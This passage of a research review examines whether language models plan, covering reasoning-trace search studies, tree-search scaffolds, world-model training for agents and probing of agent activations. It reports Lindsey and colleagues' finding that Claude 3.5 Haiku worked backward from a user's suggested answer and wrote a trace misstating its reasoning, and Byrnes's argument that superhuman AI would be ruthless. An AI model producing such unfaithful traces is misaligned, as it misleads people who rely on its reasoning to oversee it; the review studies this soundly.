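Here d is the number of choices, m is the number of solutions, and q is the chance of not overlooking the right branch. If q is 95 per cent and there are ten solutions, the model almost always succeeds with 10 choices, but it succeeds 57 per cent of the time with 50 and only 6 per cent with 100. A benchmark of short problems with many solutions would not reveal this weakness.

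To look for such failures in real traces, the researchers gave models eight kinds of problem and made them write each step in a fixed format that a program could check. One problem was to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model returned to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 after working out that it makes 19. Another repeated the same loop 90 times and ran out of tokens. Models also skipped parts of the search, backtracked to the wrong place, and gave final answers that didn't match their traces. The fixed format may have caused some of these errors, and the models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

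In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) let models reason in their own words about life-and-death problems from the board game Go. The player must find a move that captures or saves a group of stones however the opponent replies, so a good answer depends on predicting replies. A language model converted each reasoning trace into a tree of moves, and two human experts agreed with 93 to 98 per cent of the results they checked.

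The researchers compared the models with two search programs. One used a general tree search with no built-in information about good moves, and the other, KataGo, used a neural network to guide its search. In some tests the solver chose from four first moves, and in others it had to find the first move without being given options.

| Solver | Easy problems, four options | Easy problems, no options | Medium problems, no options |
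|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided search | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 21% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 46% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that even the best language models lag far behind KataGo. That is true in most of their tests, but Gemini did better than KataGo on easy problems with no answer options. Scores drop when the options are removed, which suggests that many models can recognise a good move more easily than they can find one.

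Stronger models found the correct move earlier and spent more of their trace on it. The researchers' search-efficiency score, which is higher when a model does both, matched accuracy better than a score based on token count. But some of that match follows from how the score is defined, since a model that answers correctly has usually written about the correct move. The developers of some models, including Gemini, also release only summaries of the traces, which may leave out rejected moves.

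Training can also narrow the search. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that trained reasoning models try fewer kinds of solution across repeated attempts, and that more varied training traces partly restore the range. But less branching can be a sign of skill. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), one newer model followed solutions to about the same depth as other models, with less branching and revisiting.

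### Working backward from a suggested answer

All of these studies largely treat the trace as an accurate record of the model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with its internal computation. They asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and told it that the user had worked out 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times that was 4.

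The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backward, dividing the user's 4 by five to get 0.8 and then presenting 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, which Claude could work out, the graph matched the written steps.

This reasoning is unfaithful because the trace misstates how Claude reached its answer. It also involves look-ahead, since Claude represented a number that it would write at the end and used it to choose an earlier step. Someone who read only the trace would have missed both the planning and its purpose. But this is one problem given to a small model without the long reasoning training of later models, so it shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how common it is.

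### Removing parts of a trace

Another way to test faithfulness is to delete part of a trace and check whether the answer changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They held a tournament among 27 models and collected 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. They then used GPT-5 to list the moves in each trace as a tree, starting with the model's possible moves, then the opponent's replies, and so on.

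The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting each player's turn as one move. An earlier study estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, although it inferred this from their play rather than from a written trace. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often the models won.

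To find out how models use their search, the researchers tried to predict each move with two simple formulas. A myopic player scores the board immediately after each of its possible moves and picks the highest score. A player who uses the whole tree works back from the last positions it has considered:

- on its own turn, V(s) = the highest V among the next positions;
- on the opponent's turn, V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions.

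Suppose move A leads to a position worth 3, but the opponent has a reply that lowers it to −5. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the best reply lowers it to 0. A myopic player, who ignores the replies, chooses A, while a player who considers them chooses B. For every model the researchers could fit, the formula for the myopic player predicted the moves better than the formula for the other player. When only one formula was right, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

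Chen and colleagues then edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again, starting from the edited trace. They always removed the final decision and usually removed other passages too.

| What the researchers removed | How often the move changed, in each of the three models |
|---|---|
| Only the final decision | 0–2% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32%, 39%, 60% |
| Also everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1%, 0%, 0.4% |
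| Also the later moves that followed from the chosen move | 4%, 3%, 5% |

Removing the discussion of the chosen move from the trace often changes the choice, so the trace does affect which move is chosen. The deeper look-ahead has little effect, since restoring it lowered the rate of changed moves by at most about two percentage points.

This is the best evidence here on which parts of a trace affect a decision, but it probably overstates how short-sighted the models are. If a model analyses an opponent's reply and then writes that the first move is safe, deleting the analysis but keeping that sentence leaves the result of the look-ahead in the trace. Discounting distant positions may also be reasonable, as Chen and colleagues point out, if the models often predict them wrongly. In 40 to 68 per cent of cases, the model chose the same move without any of the text about it, so it could often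 reach its choice from the rest of the trace or within its forward passes.

A model can also switch answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a 3.5B-parameter model that runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. After each repetition, the researchers checked which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favoured. It abandoned an early favourite in 32 per cent of cases, and this improved its accuracy by 34 per cent. Replacing the wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones shortened the period before it settled on an answer by 54 per cent. Some of the behaviour people look for in reasoning traces can therefore happen without appearing in them, although switching between answers doesn't show that the model predicted the consequences of each one.

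### Byrnes's argument that models mostly imitate

If a model does search in its trace, it may be pursuing an outcome, or it may have learned that people who solve problems write this way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks imitation explains most of what present language models can do. The argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) has four premises:

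1. An AI that does impressive things can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds good ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, which Byrnes calls consequentialism, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. Present language models owe almost all of their abilities to imitation.
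4. Reward training adds comparatively little to this.

Byrnes infers that present models are mostly not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. An AI that goes far beyond human knowledge would have to rely on consequentialism, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

Byrnes argues for the last two premises in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One argument is that pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while a reward conveys only whether a whole attempt succeeded. Byrnes estimates that reward training might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information even if it used half of all the computation.

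Byrnes also compares how much each stage raises the chance of success, measured in bits:

bits = log₂(chance afterwards / chance before)

In a made-up example, a random network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, which takes 322 bits, and reward training then raises it to 90 per cent, which takes another 10. Imitation accounts for most of the bits, although the model only becomes useful after reward training.

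Some experiments support this view. Yue and colleagues found that when a reward-trained model could solve a problem, the same model before that training could usually solve it too, given enough attempts. Even a model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. Byrnes also cites an interpretability study, co-written by Neel Nanda, which concluded that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has. Byrnes acknowledges that both studies used models now well behind the best ones.

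Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025, reporting problems that the original models never solved, however many attempts they made. Byrnes suspects that those problems simply needed many steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises this to 95 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

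I think Byrnes could be right, but it makes the fourth premise less important for the question of planning. Consistently choosing the right step from several familiar ones is a large part of planning. In the three-block problem, a model that already knows all four actions still has to learn to lift C first.

### Rewards, imitation and human habits

Victor Levoso objects that reward training is a growing share of language-model training, so older evidence about the importance of pretraining may not hold for long. Byrnes replies that a stage's share of computation is a poor measure of what the model learned from it. That is fair, but another reader also makes a fair point that bits are a poor measure too. A model needs many bits to store facts about towns and bakeries, and perhaps very few to change its goals or its general method of reasoning.

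Byrnes also argues that reward training can't have transformed the models, because their traces are still mostly readable. A reward that ignores the wording should gradually push a heavily trained model towards text that no person could follow. The readable traces are some evidence against a complete transformation. But Claude's cosine calculation was readable and still didn't show how Claude reached its answer, so a readable trace is weak evidence about how a model chooses.

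A more serious problem for the argument is that imitation and consequentialism need not be alternatives. Leela's policy network learned to look ahead by imitating a search program, and a language model might learn to plan by imitating how people solve problems. Byrnes partly accepts this. A model trained only on text might continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once it can use tools, the same prediction can become an action toward a goal.

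However, Byrnes thinks there is a limit to what imitation can teach. A model can imitate a person who knows category theory, a branch of mathematics, and a person who doesn't, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the months of learning in between well enough to invent a new field. Byrnes may be right, but a model that can't go beyond human knowledge in this way could still choose its next action by comparing predicted results.

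Human planning may also involve less prediction than Byrnes's two categories suggest. A student who applies to university in the last year of school is making a sensible long-term choice, but may be making it mainly because everyone else is. Over generations, people copy the routines of those who succeed, so a routine can serve a distant goal even if the person following it never works out why. People can also keep following a routine after it stops being useful, as the heavily trained people did when they kept working for food that had lost its value.

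If much of the planning in human text is routine, a model can learn to write convincing plans by learning the routines. It would do well in familiar situations and might describe its goals in detail, but it could keep following the same plan after the goal was no longer worth pursuing.

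## Search built around a model, and training that moves it inside

A program can make a language model compare actions even if the model would otherwise follow a familiar routine. The program asks the model what each action would lead to, then uses the answers to choose an action. People wrote the program, so they know exactly how it compares the actions. Researchers have since tried to train models to do these steps themselves, but it is much harder to tell how a trained model uses its predictions.

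### One pass of a tree search

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAP, an early scaffold of this kind. RAP combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs had used for years. It builds a tree in which each point is a state and each branch is an action. It extends the tree in repeated passes, usually ten or twenty, each with four steps.

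The first step, selection, decides which part of the tree to explore. At each state *s* the program takes the action *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + w × √[ln N(s) / N(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the reward that follows from taking action a in state s. N(s) is the number of earlier visits to that state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program took that action there, and w is a fixed weight. The second term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, which keeps the program from settling on one action too early.

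In the earlier three-block problem, with invented numbers and w = 1, the program has lifted B first in seven of ten passes and C first in the other three. Lifting B has the higher Q because it soon leads to B being on C, which meets half of the goal.

| First action | Q | Times tried | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift B | 0.60 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Lift C | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

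The program therefore tries C again and continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded. Suppose all three blocks are on the table in this state.

In the expansion step, the program lists the legal actions, which are picking up A, B or C. For each one, the model reads the state and the action and writes what changes, for example that the hand now holds B and B is no longer on the table. The program updates its list of facts to match. It then gives the action a reward that combines the probability the model assigns to the action with the number of goal conditions the new state meets.

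In the simulation step, the program takes the action with the highest reward, uses the model to predict the next state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. Suppose it picks up B, stacks B on C, picks up A and stacks A on B. The six actions from the start have rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 10. The last reward is large because that action reaches the goal.

The value update carries these rewards back up the tree. The rule that Hao and colleagues use for maths problems sets Q to the highest average reward found so far from an action onward. That average is 12.7 / 6 for lifting C, so its Q rises from 0.50 to about 2.1. On the next pass, lifting C scores 2.9 and lifting B scores 1.2. After the last pass, the program returns the route with the highest reward.

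Hao and colleagues describe a similar real case. When Meta's LLaMA-33B wrote a plan step by step, it met one half of the goal in a way that blocked the other half. RAP made the same mistake in its first passes, but in later passes it tried other routes and found a plan that worked.

### What the model contributes to RAP

In Blocksworld, the program does most of the planning.

| Part of the planning | Done by |
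|---|---|
| Listing the legal actions | Program |
| Judging which actions look natural | Model |
| Predicting what an action changes | Model |
| Keeping the list of facts | Program |
| Counting the goal conditions met | Program |
| Choosing branches, updating values and picking the plan | Program |

The system as a whole meets all four conditions for consequentialist planning. If you changed the goal to having B on C, the program would count different conditions and soon favour lifting B. But RAP only queries the model inside it about one action at a time, so the model doesn't need to compare anything.

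The model does more when RAP solves maths problems. It proposes smaller questions, answers them, and judges how helpful each one is. The reward combines that judgement, r₁, with how consistently the model gives the same answer, r₂:

r = r₁^α × r₂^(1−α)

According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), RAP's main innovation is using one model as both proposer and world model. In RAP, the program still selects which question to pursue.

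The RAP scaffold made a weak model, LLaMA-33B, much better at Blocksworld. On its own, the model solved 17 per cent of problems that need two actions, 2 per cent of those that need four, and none that need six. With 20 passes of RAP, it solved 100, 88 and 42 per cent. Sampling ten plans and counting a success if any was correct hardly helped, so the improvement did not come from extra attempts alone. GPT-4 solved 40 per cent of the six-action problems, almost as many as LLaMA-33B with RAP, without a scaffold or a program to rule out illegal moves.

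Hao and colleagues also tested how much each part of the reward contributed. RAP solved 88 per cent of problems with both parts, 46 per cent with only the probability the model gave each action, 21 per cent with only the count of goal conditions met, and 2 per cent with neither. The action probabilities therefore guided the search more than the goal count did, although the search needed both to work well. One reason the count helped less is that it measures progress poorly in problems like Sussman's anomaly.

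### When an action can fail

RAP samples the next state from its world model several times and keeps the most common answer. This works when every action has only one possible result, but it goes wrong when results depend on chance. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a choice between two stocks. Stock A always pays 0.9. Stock B pays 1 60 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.6 on average. A search that keeps only the most common result treats B as if it always paid 1, so it chooses B over A.

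PlanU gives each action several possible next states and stores a distribution of returns instead of a single number. It also adds a bonus for unfamiliar states. To compute the bonus, it trains one small neural network to copy the output of another on states it has visited, so a large error marks a state as unfamiliar.

The researchers tested this on a version of Blocksworld in which each action fails 20 per cent of the time. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B:

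| Actions needed | Step-by-step writing | RAP | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 24% | 55% | 84% |
| 6 | 12% | 26% | 52% |
| 8 | 1% | 18% | 24% |

PlanU also did better than RAP on a shopping website, where it completed five tasks and RAP completed two, but the test included only ten tasks.

During its simulation step, however, PlanU takes the next state from the real environment, because the same action can have different results. It learns the outcomes of actions by trying them, so its results are weak evidence that the language model can predict those outcomes. The method also needs an environment where failed attempts have minor consequences.

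### Web agents that simulate a click first

An agent on a real website can't always undo an action, such as sending a message or buying the wrong item. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) therefore introduces WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts the result of each candidate action before the agent takes one. On three benchmarks, WebDreamer beat agents that act without such predictions. It was competitive with searching the real sites and four to five times more efficient. A 7B model trained on 3.1 million synthetic web interactions predicted results about as well as GPT-4o, and surpassed it after more training on the specific sites.

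Later systems change what happens after the simulation. If every candidate action is bad, an agent that can only rank them still has to pick one. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) adds a judge, which gives each simulated outcome a confidence score and a reason. The system sends the rejected actions and the reasons back to the model, which proposes new actions. It looks only one step ahead, following a setting used in WebDreamer. *WebWorld* (2026) trains a large world model of websites. When the agent searches ahead, a separate model judges whether a page meets the user's goal.

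A log of a web agent's actions shows the result of each action it took, but not the results of the alternatives. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) collects several actions from the same page, along with the page each one leads to. It uses this data to study whether a world model's predictions help a ranking model choose between actions, and whether the predictions are more useful when the world model is trained to write out the next page or to match its representation. A prediction can describe a page well and still miss the detail that makes an action wrong, so the paper evaluates predictions by whether they help in choosing actions.

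All of these scaffolds require the agent to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) made simulation optional by giving agents a world model as a tool they could consult before acting. Many agents seldom consulted it, even when it would have improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models used it less. Llama models used it fairly readily, while GPT and Qwen models often did not. Agents that did consult it often simulated only one future, ignored the result in favour of their own reasoning, or failed to evaluate the alternatives.

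A capable model might reasonably decline to use a tool if its own predictions are better. But the errors of agents that did use the tool are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that the program does most of the comparison in web scaffolds.

### Letting a solver do the search

The model can also describe the problem and leave all of the search to a conventional planner. In the three-block problem, the model would write the preconditions and effects, the starting facts and the goal, and the planner would find the six actions. The model states the rules once, whereas in RAP it predicts every change separately.

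La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which a model turns a description in ordinary language into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into PDDL files. A planner such as Fast Downward looks for a plan, and a checking program reports errors. The model uses the report to choose a repair, such as fixing the syntax or looking for a missing constraint, or to write instructions for a new kind of repair. After at most four rounds, it translates the plan back into ordinary language.

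The researchers compared this system with the same models working alone, on four sets of PlanBench problems and on Sokoban levels with corridors 90 to 100 squares long.

| Model | PlanBench, alone | PlanBench, with planner | Sokoban, alone | Sokoban, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 92% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 75% | 90% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 98% | 98% | 76% | 68% |
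| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 98% | not given | not given |

The system raised GPT-5-mini's PlanBench average from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent, but changed Gemini-3-flash's by only about 0.1 of a percentage point. Gemini-3-flash already scored 98 per cent, which left little room for a planner to improve the result. This fits the finding by Corrêa and colleagues that the best unaided models now rival conventional planners, but it does not show that Gemini-3-flash searches as well as a planner, because these problems have become too easy for it.

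GPT-5.4 does not fit this pattern. It solved only 7 per cent of the obfuscated logistics problems on its own, but all of them with the planner. It is newer and larger than GPT-5-mini, so it is unlikely to be so much worse at planning. The low score may be due to how it was run, for instance with less reasoning before answering. Either way, GPT-5.4 could accurately describe problems that it could not solve by itself.

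Both Gemini models did worse in Sokoban with the planner. Any plan it returns has to be valid for the files it receives, so the losses probably come from files that described the wrong problem, or one the planner could not solve in time. A single wrong effect in the written rules can ruin the planner's whole plan, whereas a model that plans alone can recover from a vague idea of the rules as it goes along.

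The system also helped less with problems that involve fitting things together, such as arranging meetings. GPT-5-mini improved from 24 to 53 per cent on meeting planning, but GPT-5.4 fell from 85 to 81. The researchers also found mistakes in the reference answers. In trip planning, for example, the answers count a travel day in both cities, while the GPT models counted it only in the departure city.

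The language model GPT-5-mini graded the plans, which adds another source of error. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the unaided model's success rates varied by 6.8 points on average. This variation is too small to explain a gain of 15 points across four sets of problems, but it could explain differences of a few points on a single task.

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) favour having the language model write a solver for a whole family of problems, which people can check once and then run with little computation and without the model. They argue that plans written in one go, and hybrids with a limited search, are unsound and incomplete, meaning they can return a plan that doesn't work or miss one that exists. This is a strong argument for reliability, but if an agent relied on such a solver, its success would reveal even less about whether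 its language model plans.

### Teaching a model to write out a search

A search program can also be used to train a model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared search run by a separate program that calls the model with search the model writes out itself. They trained a 2.7B-parameter transformer from Google's Gemini family only on text records of chess and three other board games. Given a position and a move, the model writes the new position. It also lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each one.

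For chess, these estimates come from the engine Stockfish, which measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted its scores with the formula

win % = 50 + 50 × [2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score)) − 1]

A one-pawn advantage, a score of 100, becomes a 59 per cent chance of winning. The model was an accurate world model of chess. It wrote the correct next position at least 99.6 per cent of the time, even for randomly generated boards that would never occur in a real game.

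In external search, a program runs a tree search like RAP's and uses the model for every prediction, with no chess engine to supply the rules. The model's rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move and 3209 with 2,000. The 286-point gap between the first and last ratings corresponds to an expected score of about 84 per cent for the model with search against the model without it. The gaps are more trustworthy than the ratings themselves, because the researchers estimated the ratings from engines playing fast games, for which the model with search would be too slow.

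In internal search, the model runs the search itself, without an outside program. It learns to do this by training on search trees written out as text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model then writes the possible moves, the positions they lead to, the values of the replies and its final choice, all in one response. In this report's terms, this is written-out planning. The method extends an earlier one called Stream of Search, which also trained models on written records of search.

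The model played better when it had room for a larger search tree. In one position it first preferred a move to d6, but after following three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. It wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6 per cent of the time. These results are fairly strong evidence that training can move a search from a program into the text a model writes.

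The result is weaker evidence about whether a model would develop such a search without a teacher. The Sokoban agent found its method through rewards alone, while this model learned by copying recorded search trees in which Stockfish had already valued the positions. This model also can't hold a conversation, and Schultz and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to design good values for open-ended conversations.

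### Training agents to forecast their own success

Two papers from June 2026 extend outcome prediction to agents that search for information, shop online or do simulated housework. One makes the agent write a forecast before it acts, and the other uses prediction only during training.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2B-parameter model to write, before each action, what it expects to happen and how likely its plan is to succeed. They found that teaching this format late in training produced forecasts that looked convincing but were often wrong, which they call the format-capability gap. Their remedy has three stages:

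1. They took a large collection of agents' past work and inserted, at random steps, a summary of what happened next and an estimated chance of success.
2. They fine-tuned the model on examples in a fixed format, so that it would write such a forecast before acting.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward successful answers, forecasts that came true, and accurate estimates of success.

The reward for accurate estimates is

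R = I − (q − I)²

Here q is the stated chance of success, and I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states 80 per cent earns 0.96 when it succeeds and loses 0.64 when it fails. If its plans succeed 70 per cent of the time, it earns most on average by stating 70 per cent, so the rule discourages false confidence. The estimate also feeds into the reward for the action, so that actions the agent was confident about are strengthened.

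The researchers tested the agents on seven sets of questions that require looking things up. All of the agents below went through reinforcement learning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Writes before acting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No forecast | 46.1 |
| Ordinary | Forecast and chance of success | 47.0 |
| With summaries of the future | No forecast | 45.2 |
| With summaries of the future | Forecast only | 48.7 |
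| With summaries of the future | Forecast and chance of success | 49.1 |
| The same, plus rewards for accurate forecasts | Forecast and chance of success | 50.6 |

The third row is the most informative about planning. A model that had seen the summaries but wrote no forecasts did no better than an ordinary one. The summaries helped only when the agent wrote forecasts as it worked, which suggests that it uses those forecasts. But writing a forecast also gives the model more text in which to think about the question, and it might benefit from that without relying on the prediction.

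The gains are also small, especially in competition maths, where the average score rose from 28.0 to 29.5. The agent forecasts the result of one plan at a time, and the format does not require it to compare that plan with another. Zhang and colleagues say they do not claim full counterfactual reasoning.

The second paper trains prediction without asking the agent to predict anything when it acts. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning already records what happened after every action. Ordinary training uses only the reward. Their method, PaW, also trains the same model to predict the text that the environment returned:

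total loss = reward loss + λ × prediction loss, with λ = 1 − (average return / maximum return)

λ shrinks as the agent improves, and is 0.5 when the agent earns half the maximum on a task. PaW also limits the influence of unpredictable text, such as product codes. Agents trained with a standard prediction loss instead did worse than agents with no prediction training.

The researchers included two controls. One paired each action with the wrong result, and the other replaced the results with random tokens. These are the success rates for a 1.5B-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated store:

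| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With prediction of results | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With results from the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens as results | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The agent therefore gains from learning what its actions do, not just from extra practice at predicting text. The benefit was usually smaller for larger models. It was largest for a Llama model whose success rate at WebShop rose from 4 to 62 per cent. On its own, this model almost never succeeded and so had few rewards to learn from.

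After training, the agent reads the situation and writes an action, as an ordinary agent does. It might still predict the results of its actions inside its forward passes. But it could also have learned to represent, for example, whether a cupboard is open, because that helps predict what comes next, and then learned better habits that use this representation. PaW's results fit both explanations.

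A separate predictive model can also help train an agent. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents partly on pages that a world model generates. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest improvements to the training of other models. They estimate that testing every suggestion in real experiments could take over a million GPU-hours, so they used a second, frozen model to predict how much each suggestion would help and used that prediction as the reward. The trained model's suggestions improved other language models more than those of GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, did. Without regular checks against real experiments, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

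Here training uses the predictor to compare outcomes, and the trained model can then suggest actions without running it. Such a model may be very good at choosing actions that lead to a wanted result and still be model-free.

### Does the agent use its predictions?

RAP computes the value of each action from the model's predictions, so the predictions certainly affect which action it chooses. To show the same for a trained agent, researchers have to change a prediction and see whether the action changes too.

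Testing whether an agent uses its forecasts to choose actions is easiest when it writes them down. Suppose an agent is about to search for a person's birthplace and writes that the search will probably find it. Researchers could change the forecast to say that the search will return nothing useful, lower the stated chance of success, and let the agent continue. If the agent uses forecasts to choose, it should often try something else. For comparison, researchers should also make edits of the same length that don't change the predicted outcome. They could test the chess model the same way, by changing a value in its written tree and checking whether it picks a different move.

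An agent trained with PaW does not write out predictions that researchers could edit, so they would have to look in its activations for the predicted result of each available action. If they could make one action's predicted result worse without changing how the agent represents the present situation, an agent that compares outcomes should switch to another action.

Another test needs no access to activations. Suppose an agent can heat food in a microwave or an oven and has learned to use the microwave. Researchers could train only its predictions, without a task or reward, on new examples in which the microwave leaves food cold. If the agent chooses by predicting results, it should switch to the oven the next time it heats food. If prediction training only gave it better representations, it could still use the microwave while correctly predicting that the food will stay cold. Researchers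 would also need a control in which the new examples change an irrelevant appliance instead, because prediction and action share the same weights and any training could disturb both.

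## What agents represent and what they act on

An agent can have the information it needs to rank its options correctly and still choose a worse one. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap by reading the value of each available action from a model's activations and comparing these values with the model's choice. They studied Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which are all much less capable than the models in the best current agents.

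### When the activations favour a better action

In the first environment, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid and has 24 steps to reach a goal. It sees only the squares next to it, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. Luo and colleagues define the value of a move as

V(s, a) = −d(s′, g)

Here s′ is the square the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest route between them on the map so far, counting unseen squares as open. A move that leaves three steps to go has a value of −3.

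Researchers trained a linear probe to read the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In 34 to 58 per cent of the test states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2 per cent, the model chose the best move but the probe ranked a different one first.

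The second environment was the simulated store WebShop, where nobody can calculate exactly what a click is worth, so the researchers estimated it by letting the model continue from each click 40 times and averaging the final reward. That reward depends on how well the purchase fits the request. The probe had to pick the product that would earn more. The probe was right and the model wrong at 40 to 44 per cent of the decision points, while the opposite happened at 8 to 13 per cent.

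The grid probe probably did not solve the puzzle by itself, because a linear probe can do very little calculation. It also ranked moves correctly where heading straight for the goal would have failed because of an obstacle. The WebShop result is weaker evidence, because matching the words of a product to the words of the request already works well there.

In both environments, the probe also had an advantage over the model because it had learned from correct answers which activation patterns go with a good move. The model may contain all the information needed to rank its options without ranking them.

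### Pushing the model towards the better action

Luo and colleagues first tried to change the model's choice by pushing its activations in the direction the probe reads, which had small and inconsistent effects. Their second method, natural value transport, starts from changes that the model itself produces. In the grid, they gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. They recorded how the decoded values (Δv) and the activations (Δh) differed within each pair, then fitted a matrix B so that

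Δh ≈ B Δv

To favour a move, the researchers multiply B by the desired change in values and add the result to the activations. These edits shifted the model's preferences more consistently than random edits of the same size, mainly in the later layers.

During play, the probe picked an action and the edit pushed the model towards it. Grid results are the share of 100 maps solved, and WebShop results are the average reward out of 1:

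| Model | Grid, unsteered | Grid, steered | WebShop, unsteered | WebShop, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59% | 68% | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Most of these gains are modest. Part of the improvement in the grid may come from a safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move.

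It is also unclear whether the edit changes only value. Blocking a square changes the model's map as well as the length of the route, so the edit may work by changing the map. To isolate value, researchers would have to change how much the goal is worth without changing the map. Still, the mismatch between probe and choice shows that finding action values in an agent's activations is not enough to conclude that the agent uses them to choose.

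### Changing the reasoning and changing the activations

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked GPT-OSS-20B's preferred move during its written reasoning in a larger grid, where the agent had to fetch a key to open a door. The researchers interrupted each reasoning trace at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the trace. When the model later stated a decision in the trace, its preference had nearly always settled already, usually hundreds of tokens earlier.

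The researchers then combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and the move that matched the prompt 13 to 17 per cent. When the researchers added one sentence calling the model's second-favourite move correct, the model usually changed its choice. It did so in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the move it eventually made already had a probability of at least 95 per cent.

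Editing the activations had much less effect. Steering the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning towards a chosen move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random edit. When the researchers replaced all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision, the model switched to that decision's move 21 per cent of the time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model could still read the earlier reasoning when the researchers edited the last 12 tokens. Also, a sentence naming the correct move is almost an instruction, which a model can follow without comparing outcomes. Still, the experiments suggest this agent's choice depends heavily on the text it has written.

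Some mistakes come from inaccurate internal information rather than a failure to use good information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers decoded GPT-OSS-20B's map of a grid from its activations. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the decoded map. Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since a distorted map can make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of what the agent uses.

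Other mistakes are harder to explain by a wrong map. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly reports that tool-using agents with 7 or 8 billion parameters recognise that their results are useless but mostly keep querying.

### How long a written plan keeps its influence

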